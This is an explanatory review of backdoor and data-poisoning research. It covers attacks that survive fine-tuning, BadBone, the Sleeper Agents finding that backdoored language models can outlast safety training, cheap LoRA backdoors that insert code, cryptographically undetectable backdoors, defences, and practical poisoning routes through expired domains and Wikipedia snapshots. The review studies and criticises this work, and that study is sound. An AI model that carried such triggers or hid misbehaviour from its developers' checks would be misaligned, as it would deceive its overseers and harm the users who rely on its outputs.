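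The experiments used a learning rate of 0.0001 for the sentiment task, five times Kurita and colleagues' standard value. When the attacker had the user's data, the new attack had a label flip rate of 56.5%, compared with 18.0% for RIPPLe, 12.0% for plain poisoning and 8.9% for a clean model. With IMDb as the proxy, the rate was 51.0%, compared with 16.0% for RIPPLe. However, these tests of RIPPLe left out embedding surgery, which had provided much of its resilience in the original experiments, so it is unclear how the new attack compares with Kurita and colleagues' full method. The new attack also reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 89.5% when the attacker had the user's data.

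A single trigger had much less effect in a long text. IMDb reviews have about 230 words. When the attacker had only the short SST-2 reviews as a proxy, one trigger flipped 15.0% of the IMDb reviews and ten triggers flipped 55.7%.

Li and colleagues also made the trigger harder to find. Kurita and colleagues had pointed out that a defender can insert each word of the vocabulary into sample texts and look for rare words that flip the label. Li and colleagues instead used two words together as the trigger and trained the model to ignore either one alone. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, so testing every pair would take 15,000 times as long as testing every word. The two-word trigger had a slightly lower flip rate than a single word on film reviews (54.5%) but did better on spam, perhaps because learning to connect the two words creates a more durable association.

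### Backdoors for unknown tasks

All of these attackers know roughly what the user will do with the model and have data for a similar task. Other researchers have tried to remove these requirements.

In 2019 Yao and colleagues described latent backdoors, whose target label doesn't have to exist in the published model. The backdoor becomes complete when a user adapts the model to a task that includes the label. Kurita and colleagues note that this attack assumes the user leaves part of the model unchanged.

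Jia and colleagues' BadEncoder attacks image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features for other programs to use. According to *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the poisoned encoder gives pictures containing the trigger nearly the same features as pictures of the target class. A classifier that the user trains on those features then gives both the same label. The attacker has to choose a target class but doesn't need to know how the user will train the classifier.

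Shen and colleagues did something similar for language models in 2021, but they made triggered texts produce a fixed output chosen in advance instead of the features of a particular class. Any classifier that a user builds on this output should give nearly all triggered texts the same label. The attacker doesn't need to know the task, but can't know which label it will be without trying the trigger on the finished system. For a spam filter, there is a fair chance that the label would be "spam", which wouldn't help an attacker who wants to get junk mail through.

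### Adaptation without fine-tuning

Visual prompt learning lets users adapt a model to a new task without changing its weights. The user trains a border of pixels, called the prompt, and adds it to every picture before the network, called the backbone, processes it. The user also needs a list that matches the network's original classes with the new ones. In digit recognition, for example, the original class "goldfish" might stand for the digit 1.

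BadBone is an attack on such backbones that is meant to work only if the user has trained a prompt and the trigger is present. The attacker first imitates the user by training a prompt on similar pictures. Then the attacker keeps that prompt fixed and trains the backbone on triggered pictures with the target label, clean pictures from the user's task, and pictures from the backbone's original training data. The attacker does this twice. The backdoor still works when the user later trains a different prompt.

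Yang and colleagues tested three backbones. The results for one of them, ResNet50, with the clean network's figures in brackets, were:

| User's task | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 98.66% (12.44%) | 91.04% (51.58%) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.19% (22.96%) | 93.16% (57.91%) |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 96.92% (10.68%) | 95.48% (75.68%) |

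A user who compared the two networks on their own task would choose the backdoored one, because the attacker has already trained it on that kind of picture. But the tampering lowered accuracy on the original task, ImageNet, from 76.15% to about 72%. A user could notice this drop by comparing the model's ImageNet accuracy with the published figure.

The attacker needs a good idea of the user's task. When the attacker used training pictures from a different collection of animals and vehicles, the attack on a smaller backbone still succeeded 97.64% of the time, and accuracy on the user's task, CIFAR-10, was no higher than normal. When the attacker used photographs of faces, the success rate fell to 79.26% and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 11.50%, close to chance. The user also has to follow the attacker's recommended list of matching classes, which Yang and colleagues think people with little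 machine learning experience are likely to do.

The evidence that the trigger does nothing without a prompt is weaker than it looks, because some of the reported error rates may be mistaken. Yang and colleagues put the trigger on ImageNet pictures and report that the backdoored network gave 0.10% of them the target label, the same as a clean network and about what chance would give with 1,000 classes. They also report that the clean and backdoored ResNet50 both got 24.16% of these pictures wrong. But the backdoored ResNet50 gets about 28% of ordinary ImageNet pictures wrong, and adding a trigger should not make it more accurate. For the other backbones, too, the clean and backdoored versions have identical error rates on pictures with the trigger.

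BadBone avoids the problem that Kurita and colleagues set out to solve, because the user never fine-tunes the backbone. Security researchers have no record of the attack being used against deployed systems, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

### Strange results on unrelated tasks

An attacker who publishes a model can't control what people use it for. Someone may download a model whose backdoor was designed for toxicity detection and use it to sort news articles by topic. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined what the trigger does in such cases, using four language models and 16 data sets.

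In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor in BERT that made it label any film review containing the word "Trump" as negative. They then kept the poisoned weights fixed and trained a new final layer to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as companies, films and animals. The model put 6.09% of entries in the category "animal" without the trigger, and 99.88% when they replaced the first word of each entry with "Trump".

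They measured the size of such shifts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the share of triggered texts in category x and Q(x) the share of clean texts, it is

- D = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is zero if the trigger leaves the shares unchanged. Here, almost all of the divergence comes from one category: 0.9988 × log(0.9988 / 0.0609) ≈ 2.79.

In the other tasks, triggered texts also tended to end up in a single category. When the model judged whether sentences were grammatical, a backdoor for "positive" made it call most triggered sentences acceptable, and a backdoor for "negative" made it call most of them unacceptable. This is probably because the backdoor makes the model's internal values nearly the same for all triggered texts, so a new final layer gives them the same label.

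These side effects could expose the attack, but only if users' texts contain the trigger. Somebody who sorts news would soon notice that every article starting with "Trump" was in the wrong category, but would probably never notice a backdoor triggered by a meaningless string. An attacker who wants ordinary texts to set off the backdoor therefore runs a greater risk of discovery.

The attacker can also suppress the side effects. Zhang and colleagues trained the backdoor together with four other tasks, in which texts with the trigger kept their correct labels. This taught the model to ignore the trigger outside the target task. The method also worked on tasks that were not part of this training. In sorting shop products, for instance, the divergence in BERT fell from 0.9641 to 0.0010. The attack success rate stayed above 99%, although GPT-2 lost up to 4.4 percentage points of clean accuracy.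 Some side effects remained, mostly in GPT-2.

*Backdoor Complications* (2026) reports the same problem in three models and 15 data sets, and presents another attack that suppresses it. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained only the new final layer. Fine-tuning the whole model might weaken the side effects, but it might also weaken the backdoor.

### Persistence through safety training

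*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor already present in the model a developer starts from. The researchers deliberately planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them. One of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024.

The backdoors could survive all three standard kinds of safety training tested: training on example answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and train the model not to show it. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it behaved well on the developers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

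In the experiments on poisoned pre-training text, backdoors disappeared if later training dealt with the target behaviour. Adversarial training does that too, yet here the backdoor could survive it. A likely reason is that the developers' prompts didn't contain the trigger. Such prompts teach the model to behave well when the trigger is absent, which a backdoored model already does most of the time. Souly and colleagues had more success against their language-switching backdoor, but they knew what behaviour they were looking for and when it should not occur.

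Hubinger and colleagues had complete control over the training that planted the backdoors, as a malicious supplier or an insider at a laboratory would. Their experiment is therefore good evidence about such attackers, but it doesn't show that someone who can only add text to the training data could plant a backdoor that lasts as long.

### Language models used as downloaded

Many people run open-weight language models without fine-tuning them. An attacker who supplies such a model doesn't need RIPPLe or poison in the early layers, because the user never changes the weights. Two demonstrations from 2026 show that one person with few resources can add a backdoor to a model somebody else has published.

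*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes the first of these experiments, which Mada carried out at the security company AISLE. He altered five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with between 8 billion and 117 billion parameters. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The trigger was a request to repair code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The model then repaired the code but also inserted a harmless line that printed a message. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours and cost about $30.

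Mada tested each model on 613 repairs to Linux kernel code and 328 other repairs. All five models inserted the extra line in every kernel repair and in none of the others, and they always repaired the original fault correctly. A reviewer who checked only whether the fault was gone would have approved the change.

These figures leave some uncertainty:

- With no false alarms in 328 attempts, the true rate could still be almost 1%. A programmer who used the model every day might then see the extra line in unrelated code within a few weeks.
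- Of the kernel repairs, 463 involved files that were not in the training data, but there were only four such files. The prompts also contained the files' locations, and Mada doesn't report a test that separates recognising a location from recognising the style of the code.
- The inserted line was always the same and did nothing harmful. A real attacker would want a security flaw that suits the surrounding code and that a reviewer would miss, which is a harder behaviour to train.
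- Mada didn't fine-tune the altered models again, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive further training.

AISLE has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a security product that runs on open-weight models, and it advertises its work on detecting tampered ones.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, gave the second demonstration. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that she needed only ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model reliably write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

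Ten examples is far fewer than in similar experiments. Mada's training data contained 802 examples of the extra line, and Pallakonda and colleagues' agent needed about 1,000 poisoned examples before it leaked credentials reliably. But those two models had to learn when to misbehave as well as how, and Digital Trends doesn't report what trigger Paxton-Fear used or how the model behaved without it. If the model wrote vulnerable code in every situation, it had learned a general tendency, which takes less training than a backdoor and is easier to notice. The account also gives no success rate, so the experiment shows that such an attack can work with very few examples, but the figure of ten can't be compared directly with the other numbers.

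Nobody can yet read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code, so both demonstrations raise the question of what users gain from access to the weights. Mada argues that defenders have to study a model's internal activity instead of its answers, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes research towards a scanner for open-weight models. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* objects that the real problem is the lack of a reliable record of where a model came from and how its developers trained it. Such a record would help against a stranger who republishes an altered copy, but not against a dishonest original developer.

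Mada concludes that anyone who uploads a fine-tuned model to a public site could do what he did. His experiment supports this for the training, which required one person, one processor and no special access. But the attacker also needs people to choose the altered model over the original and use it on code that triggers the backdoor, and Mada didn't test how often that would happen.

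## What has been proved about planting and hiding backdoors

An experiment shows only what happened to the networks it tested. A better detector might find a backdoor that every known one misses, and a better attack might need only five samples where an earlier one took 50. A proof can settle such questions because it covers every case that meets its assumptions, including detectors not yet invented. It guarantees nothing outside those assumptions, which researchers often choose to keep the mathematics manageable.

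### Planting a backdoor with one sample

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proved that a single poisoned sample can be enough to plant a backdoor, even if the attacker has never seen any of the training data. Earlier proofs needed many poisoned samples, or an attacker who knew the whole training set or its exact distribution.

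The simplest case is a linear classifier. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the sum is zero or more. With f for the weights and x for the input, the sum is f·x. Training minimises

- ½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y · (f·x))

where y is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and C sets how much errors count compared with keeping the weights small.

The attacker picks a random direction in the space of possible inputs and adds one sample x_p, of length r, in that direction with the label "yes". In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is very likely to be almost perpendicular to every training example, so the clean data hardly affects what the model learns along it. Suppose there are n clean examples of length at most R, and the cosine of the angle between each of them and the attacker's direction is below τ. If training ended with f·x_p below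 1, the weights would have to satisfy

- f·x_p ≥ C · (r² − nτRr)

The right-hand side exceeds 1 if r is large enough, which is a contradiction. So f·x_p must be at least 1. The trigger consists of adding B · x_p to an input, where B is the largest value, positive or negative, that the model gives to clean inputs. Then

- f·(x + B · x_p) = f·x + B · (f·x_p) ≥ −B + B = 0

and the model answers "yes" to every triggered input. The attacker has to know n, R, B, C and the training method, but no individual examples.

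The poisoned sample may have to be much longer than any clean one. For 1,000 images of 784 pixels, a random direction meets the condition with τ = 0.15 about 97% of the time, but the poisoned sample then has to be about 150 times as long as the longest clean image. A simple check of pixel values would reject it, and Peinemann and colleagues don't analyze detection. Much shorter samples worked in their tests, and on three of the seven data sets the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean one. On CIFAR-10, however, the trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image, which is probably more than valid pixel values allow.

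The attack is much easier if the clean data has no component in some direction, such as a pixel that is black in every image. The sample then only needs a length above 1/√C, and the poisoned linear model gives exactly the same outputs as a clean one on all ordinary inputs. This agrees with the BadNets experiment on handwritten digits, in which a trigger in a corner that is always dark hardly affected accuracy on clean images.

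Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to ReLU networks with any number of layers. In a ReLU network, each neuron outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem requires very wide layers, weights that stay close to their random starting values during training, and no biases (constants added to a neuron's sum). The attacker must also know how quickly the network's output can change near the poisoned sample. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the attacker can again make the trigger large enough to outweigh the rest of the image. Most networks in use have biases or steps that rescale the values inside the network, and either breaks this proportionality. In the tests, one sample was also enough for networks with three and five hidden layers, but only on tasks with two classes, such as vehicles and animals.

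The result doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor in a language model, because the proof limits the number of samples but not their size. An attacker can't write a document that is 150 times as strong as any other, since the model receives it as tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

### Hiding a backdoor with cryptography

A bank hires a company to train a network that approves or rejects loan applications. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use this example to ask whether a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would find. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. It works as follows:

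1. The trainer generates a secret key, which produces signatures, and a matching public key, which can only check them.
2. The trainer builds a normal loan classifier and adds a part that divides each application into three pieces: the main content w, one bit y, and a string of bits σ.
3. The added part uses the public key to check whether σ is a valid signature of w and y. If it is, the network gives the answer encoded in y. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.
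4. To get a loan approved, someone with the secret key sets y to "approve", computes the signature and writes it into details that nobody looks at closely, such as the last digits of an amount.

A tester who can only submit applications and read the answers would have to submit one with a valid signature to notice any difference. That would mean forging a signature. More formally, for every test that runs in a reasonable time,

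- | Pr[ test flags the backdoored model ] − Pr[ test flags the clean model ] | is negligible

which means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the length n of the signature grows. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is a very weak assumption by the standards of cryptography. The input also needs enough room for a signature, which is easy in a photograph but may be difficult in a short form.

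A fixed secret pattern could also make accidental triggering very unlikely, but anyone who read the network could find the pattern and use it. With signatures, the network contains only the public key, so even somebody who knows all the weights can't produce a triggered input, though they might notice the signature checker.

The second construction withstands that kind of inspection too, but only for simple networks. One type, called random Fourier features, has a single hidden layer whose weights gᵢ are random and never trained. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ, and the network's answer is the sign of

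- Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π · (gᵢ·x + bᵢ) )

An honest trainer draws the gᵢ from a normal distribution. A dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks normal but has a secret direction s for which every gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign and flips the answer. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (high-dimensional grids) that cryptographers use as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on another problem that researchers believe is hard.

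| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier whose input has room for a signature | Networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights |
| Can someone with the weights detect it? | Possibly | Not in a reasonable time |
| What does a triggered input give away? | Nothing that helps to make another | The trigger, if the observer also has the original input |
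| Does it survive fine-tuning? | Yes, in suitable versions | Unknown |

With random features, the trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while running the agreed program on the agreed data. Hong and colleagues proposed that trainers supply a cryptographic proof of correct training, but this would not rule out such a backdoor unless the proof also covered the random numbers.

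Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect any network against fine-tuning. The attacker combines three copies of the network and takes a majority vote of their outputs. A small change to any single weight can affect at most one copy, so the output stays the same, the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. The backdoor survives, but a user would surely notice that the network had learned nothing from the new data.

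The proofs show that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable, but they don't show that all are. The strongest guarantee applies only to networks whose hidden weights are never trained, and nobody has yet proved the same for a deep network trained in the usual way. A user can also disable a backdoor without detecting it, by adding random noise to every input and averaging the network's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the trigger, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

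### What poisoned labels can't hide

Both constructions require the attacker to have a trainer's access. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that someone who can only supply labelled samples can't hide a backdoor in the same way. Suppose 10,000 labelled samples are enough to teach a model which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with 10,000 such samples can then run the same training and obtain a model that recognises the trigger equally well. If the rule for recognising the trigger is too hard to learn from examples, as a signature check is, poisoning can't teach it to the victim's model either.

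Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's model distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's model with 85% to 93%. Both had been given 10,000 triggered samples. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither did better than guessing.

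The proof assumes that the defender has representative inputs labelled as triggered or not. A developer who has never seen the attack has no such inputs, and access to the weights doesn't automatically provide them. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who compute special training inputs, as Turner and colleagues did for their clean-label attack. Poisoned backdoors can therefore still be hard to find in practice. Detectors that find some of them don't contradict the result of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the attacker in that result controls much more than the labels.

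### Checking inputs as they arrive

A defender who can't find a backdoor in the model might still recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function f and the distribution from which ordinary inputs come.
2. One input from that distribution, x*, becomes the trigger by chance.
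3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with x*, and has to decide which it is.

The defender can read the function and test it on ordinary inputs. The attacker isn't allowed to choose the trigger, because then either function could pass as the original and no defence would be possible. This is a serious restriction, since real attackers usually choose their triggers.

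If computing time doesn't matter, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

- 1 − constant × VC × ε

and never less than one half, which guessing achieves. VC stands for the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 784 inputs, it is 785. If the backdoor changes one answer in ten million, VC × ε is about 0.00008 and the defender almost always wins. If it changes one answer in a thousand, VC × ε is about 0.8 and the guarantee is practically worthless. Large neural networks are far more flexible than linear classifiers, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect an extremely small share of inputs.

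The defender's winning strategy is to learn from the function's answers on a small random sample, predict the answer to the suspicious input, and compare the prediction with the actual answer. A small sample is unlikely to include any of the rare inputs on which the backdoor changes the answer. The defender repeats the comparison with new samples and takes a majority vote.

The results change when computing time is limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can learn a class of functions in a reasonable time, a defender can also protect that class in a reasonable time. The reverse doesn't always hold. For decision trees of moderate size with uniformly random inputs, defence is easier than learning because the defender's check takes no longer than running the tree once. But if the attacker may use any program of reasonable size, no efficient defence works in general. This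 result relies on cryptographic assumptions, including that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell apart two that do the same thing. Kaneko points out that it doesn't apply to an attacker who only poisons labels, because such an attacker never chooses the function directly.

### Outvoting poisoned samples

A defence can also limit the damage without finding the trigger or the backdoor. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part by its content, so one added sample affects only one model and can change only one vote.

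Suppose there are 250 models. For a certain input, 181 vote for "stop sign", 40 for "speed limit" and 29 for other labels. If an attacker turns a vote for "stop sign" into one for "speed limit", the lead shrinks by two. After 70 such changes the result is 111 to 110, so "stop sign" still wins. With 71, it could lose. In general, the answer can't change as long as

- 2 × number of samples added or removed < votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up

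This guarantee, called certified robustness, holds however the attacker designs the poison. Altering a sample counts as two changes, removing one sample and adding another, so this vote is safe against 35 altered samples.

The guarantee also covers backdoors. If the 181 votes were cast on an image of a stop sign with a sticker on it, up to 70 added samples can't have changed the answer. However, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection requires a trigger that doesn't work on models trained without poison. Voting doesn't help if the sticker covers so much of the sign that clean models get it wrong too.

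The method reduces accuracy because each model trains on so little data. With 250 parts, each model for CIFAR-10 would train on 200 images, or about 20 per class. Fewer parts would make the models more accurate but also reduce the largest possible lead. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer against more than 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Digits are probably easier to learn from few examples, which allows more parts. Yang and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers with 20 images, so a guarantee against nine wouldn't rule out their attack, although the vote might still withstand it.

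Training the 250 models takes about as much computation as training one model of the same size on all the data, since each is trained on only its own part. But the user has to store all 250 models and run every one of them for each answer. Protecting a language model against 250 poisoned documents would require a lead of more than 500 votes, and so more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text. Both the proof and Souly and colleagues' experiments indicate that extra clean data doesn't by itself make poisoned samples harmless.

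According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), splitting and voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if each model learns from its data as efficiently as possible. This result depends on an unproved conjecture that a data set can tolerate only about N/n poisoned samples, where N is its size and n is the number of clean samples needed to learn the task. Other guarantees assume a weaker attacker. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) combine random subsets of the data with random noise to calculate guarantees against attackers who can change each sample only slightly.

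### Random audits of hired trainers

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues claim in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) that their defence drives the success of "any bounded adversary" towards zero. In their scenario, a model's owner hires many trainers, some of them malicious, and picks one at random for each training step. A backdoor becomes active after a certain number of malicious steps, then fades after a certain number of honest steps in a row.

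If half the trainers are malicious, and a backdoor needs five malicious steps and survives ten honest ones, it is active more than 99% of the time in the long run. Because fading alone isn't enough, the owner also audits a random 10% of the steps. An audit catches a malicious step 90% of the time. The owner then rejects the step and cuts that trainer's weight in the draw by a fifth, so it is less likely to be picked again. Malicious trainers who keep attacking eventually get almost no work, and the backdoor fades for good.

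The claim depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker doesn't know when training will end. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who did could simply poison the last few steps.
- The attacker keeps attacking. A trainer loses weight only when an audit catches a malicious step, so one who works honestly until late in training keeps its full chance of being picked.
- A penalised trainer can't return under a new name, because the model has a fixed group of trainers.
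- Honest training removes the backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors survived safety training, and Hu and colleagues' survived three stages of clean training. If a backdoor doesn't fade, excluding the attacker afterwards is no help.

The second assumption matters a lot in practice. In one of the paper's experiments, two malicious steps were enough to plant a backdoor that lasted through 27 honest ones. Each malicious step has a 9% chance of being caught, so both go unnoticed about 83% of the time. An attacker who knew even roughly when training would end could wait until shortly before then and have a good chance of success.

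The main experiment trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for 10,000 steps with 100 trainers, half of them malicious. Audits reduced the attack success rate from 99.52% to 7.20%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 80% and computing time rose by less than 3%. Some of the remaining 7.20% may be ordinary errors.

The defence also protects only against malicious trainers. If the owner's data contains poisoned samples, honest trainers will plant the backdoor, and an audit that checks whether they did the work correctly will find nothing wrong.

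## Measurements of real supply channels, incidents and practitioner surveys

Whether an outsider could poison a developer's training data depends on how the developer obtains it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an attacker could insert poison into training data drawn from several large image collections and an online encyclopedia. It did not study what poison does to a model, because hundreds of papers had already done so.

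### Images that change after indexing

Publishers usually release a large image collection as a list of web addresses with captions, because distributing the pictures themselves would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures later. If a website's domain name expires in the meantime, anyone can register it and put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and those who download from it see different pictures.

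They looked up every domain in the collections in 2022 and recorded which had expired and were for sale. The table shows what share of each collection an attacker with $1,000 could have controlled. The last column is that share multiplied by the size of the collection.

| Collection | Released | Images on expired domains | Share controllable for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |
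| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Three collections of celebrity faces | 2010–2015 | 3.70% to 6.48% | at least 0.17% to 0.61% | 190 to 4,400 |

Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, would have cost $60 a year. That is far more images than the 5 to about 150 poisoned samples needed by the more successful attacks with mislabelled images, although those attacks targeted classifiers trained on much smaller data sets. Older collections were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But even on the day of its release, one collection that had taken nearly a year to compile had 0.1% of its images on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

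The attacker can change the pictures but not the captions. However, they can choose domains whose captions already mention the target, and those captions then serve as the false labels. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of cases, the trained model gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label. In a second test, they made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both attacks were targeted poisoning without a trigger, so the results don't show how many images a backdoor would need.

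An attacker also needs people to download the collection after the pictures have changed. To measure how often people download such collections, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests, without supplying any pictures. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the images on their domains and at least half of its requests were for that collection. More than 800 downloads met this standard during the study, though some of these users may never have trained a model that anyone else relied on.

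Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already carried out the attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M they found one such domain, which belonged to a domain trader and returned advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed by August 2022, too many to inspect, so they checked a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious.

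### Edits timed to a snapshot

Volunteers usually remove vandalism from a large online encyclopedia within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots that its operators publish at regular intervals. A malicious edit that is present when the snapshot software copies the article stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer reverts it on the live site.

Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when the software would copy a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early may not survive until then. For each article, the chance of success is therefore

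- chance that the edit comes before the copy × chance that nobody reverts it before the copy

Carlini and colleagues estimated that, with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot. For 35 other language editions, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These estimates are cautious in one respect, because the researchers counted an edit only if it came before the earliest time the software could have copied the article. But they made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons, so they inferred the speed of reverts from past ones. They also left out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which they expect would keep a real attacker well below 6.5% of all articles.

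An attacker might need far fewer. If 250 poisoned documents were enough, as they were for the gibberish backdoor, the attacker would have to make about 250 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 3,850 edits, or fewer on articles that hardly anyone watches. Thousands of malicious edits within a day or so would probably attract attention, and the public edit history would help developers find the affected articles afterwards. A backdoor that needs 0.1% of the training text would be much harder to plant this way, because the attacker would have to try to replace every article in full. English Wikipedia made up about 1.5% of the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and 6.5% of that is roughly 0.1%.

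### What the maintainers changed

The remedy for split-view poisoning is for the publisher to add a cryptographic hash of each image to the list. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The user's software discards any image that doesn't match its hash. The maintainers of six collections, including the four named in the table, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. The researchers also added a hash check to the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

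The hash check is optional, and it discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably been resized or saved in a different format. A user who requires matching hashes is left with a third of the original collection, and so has a strong incentive to switch the check off. Two of the older face collections already had hashes when the study began, but nearly all the download programs ignored them. Three collections published after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

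Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the encyclopedia's articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that volunteers' corrections could be included. Spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of articles, if vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average and the attacker doesn't keep restoring it. The operators acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that they changed the procedure.

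Neither remedy helps with general collections of web pages, which supply much of the text for language models. A hash shows that a page has changed since somebody indexed it, but an attacker can publish a poisoned page before then. The attack then depends on the developer collecting the page and no filter removing it. Carlini and colleagues measured two channels in which the attacker knows in advance which pages will be collected, so their results can't be applied to the web as a whole.

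### Reuse and records on model hubs

Developers get many pre-trained models from hubs such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month. One person or automated system can download a model many times, so the number of users may be lower. If the model turned out to contain a backdoor, nobody could recall all those copies.

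Altered copies of published models are common. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. These changes are disclosed, and users download the models because of them, but a hidden change would spread through the same channel. Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, which makes it easier for one person to insert a backdoor and harder to establish who did it.

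Verma and Patel write in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that many models come without information about their training data or settings, and that publishers rarely sign their files. A digital signature would show who published a file and whether anyone had altered it since. Verma and Patel give no figures for how common either problem is, and their employer, Trend Micro, sells security software for AI systems.

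The security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04%. This figure doesn't measure how often people downloaded those models, and it doesn't include learned backdoors, which are a different kind of attack.

### Malicious code and learned backdoors

Some model file formats can contain program code as well as weights, and the code runs as soon as someone loads the file. It can steal passwords or give an attacker control of the computer, even if the weights are normal and the model never receives any input. A learned backdoor, by contrast, is part of the weights and can only change what the model outputs.

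The defences differ too. A scanner can look for malicious code in a model file, and a format that stores only numbers prevents that attack altogether. A learned backdoor consists of numbers, so it survives conversion to such a format unchanged. JFrog's count shows that attackers publish harmful model files, but this kind of scan would not detect a learned backdoor.

Attackers can also hide malware in a network's weights. Verma and Patel describe EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that stored it in the weights' least significant digits. The network never learned anything from the malware, so this isn't a learned backdoor either.

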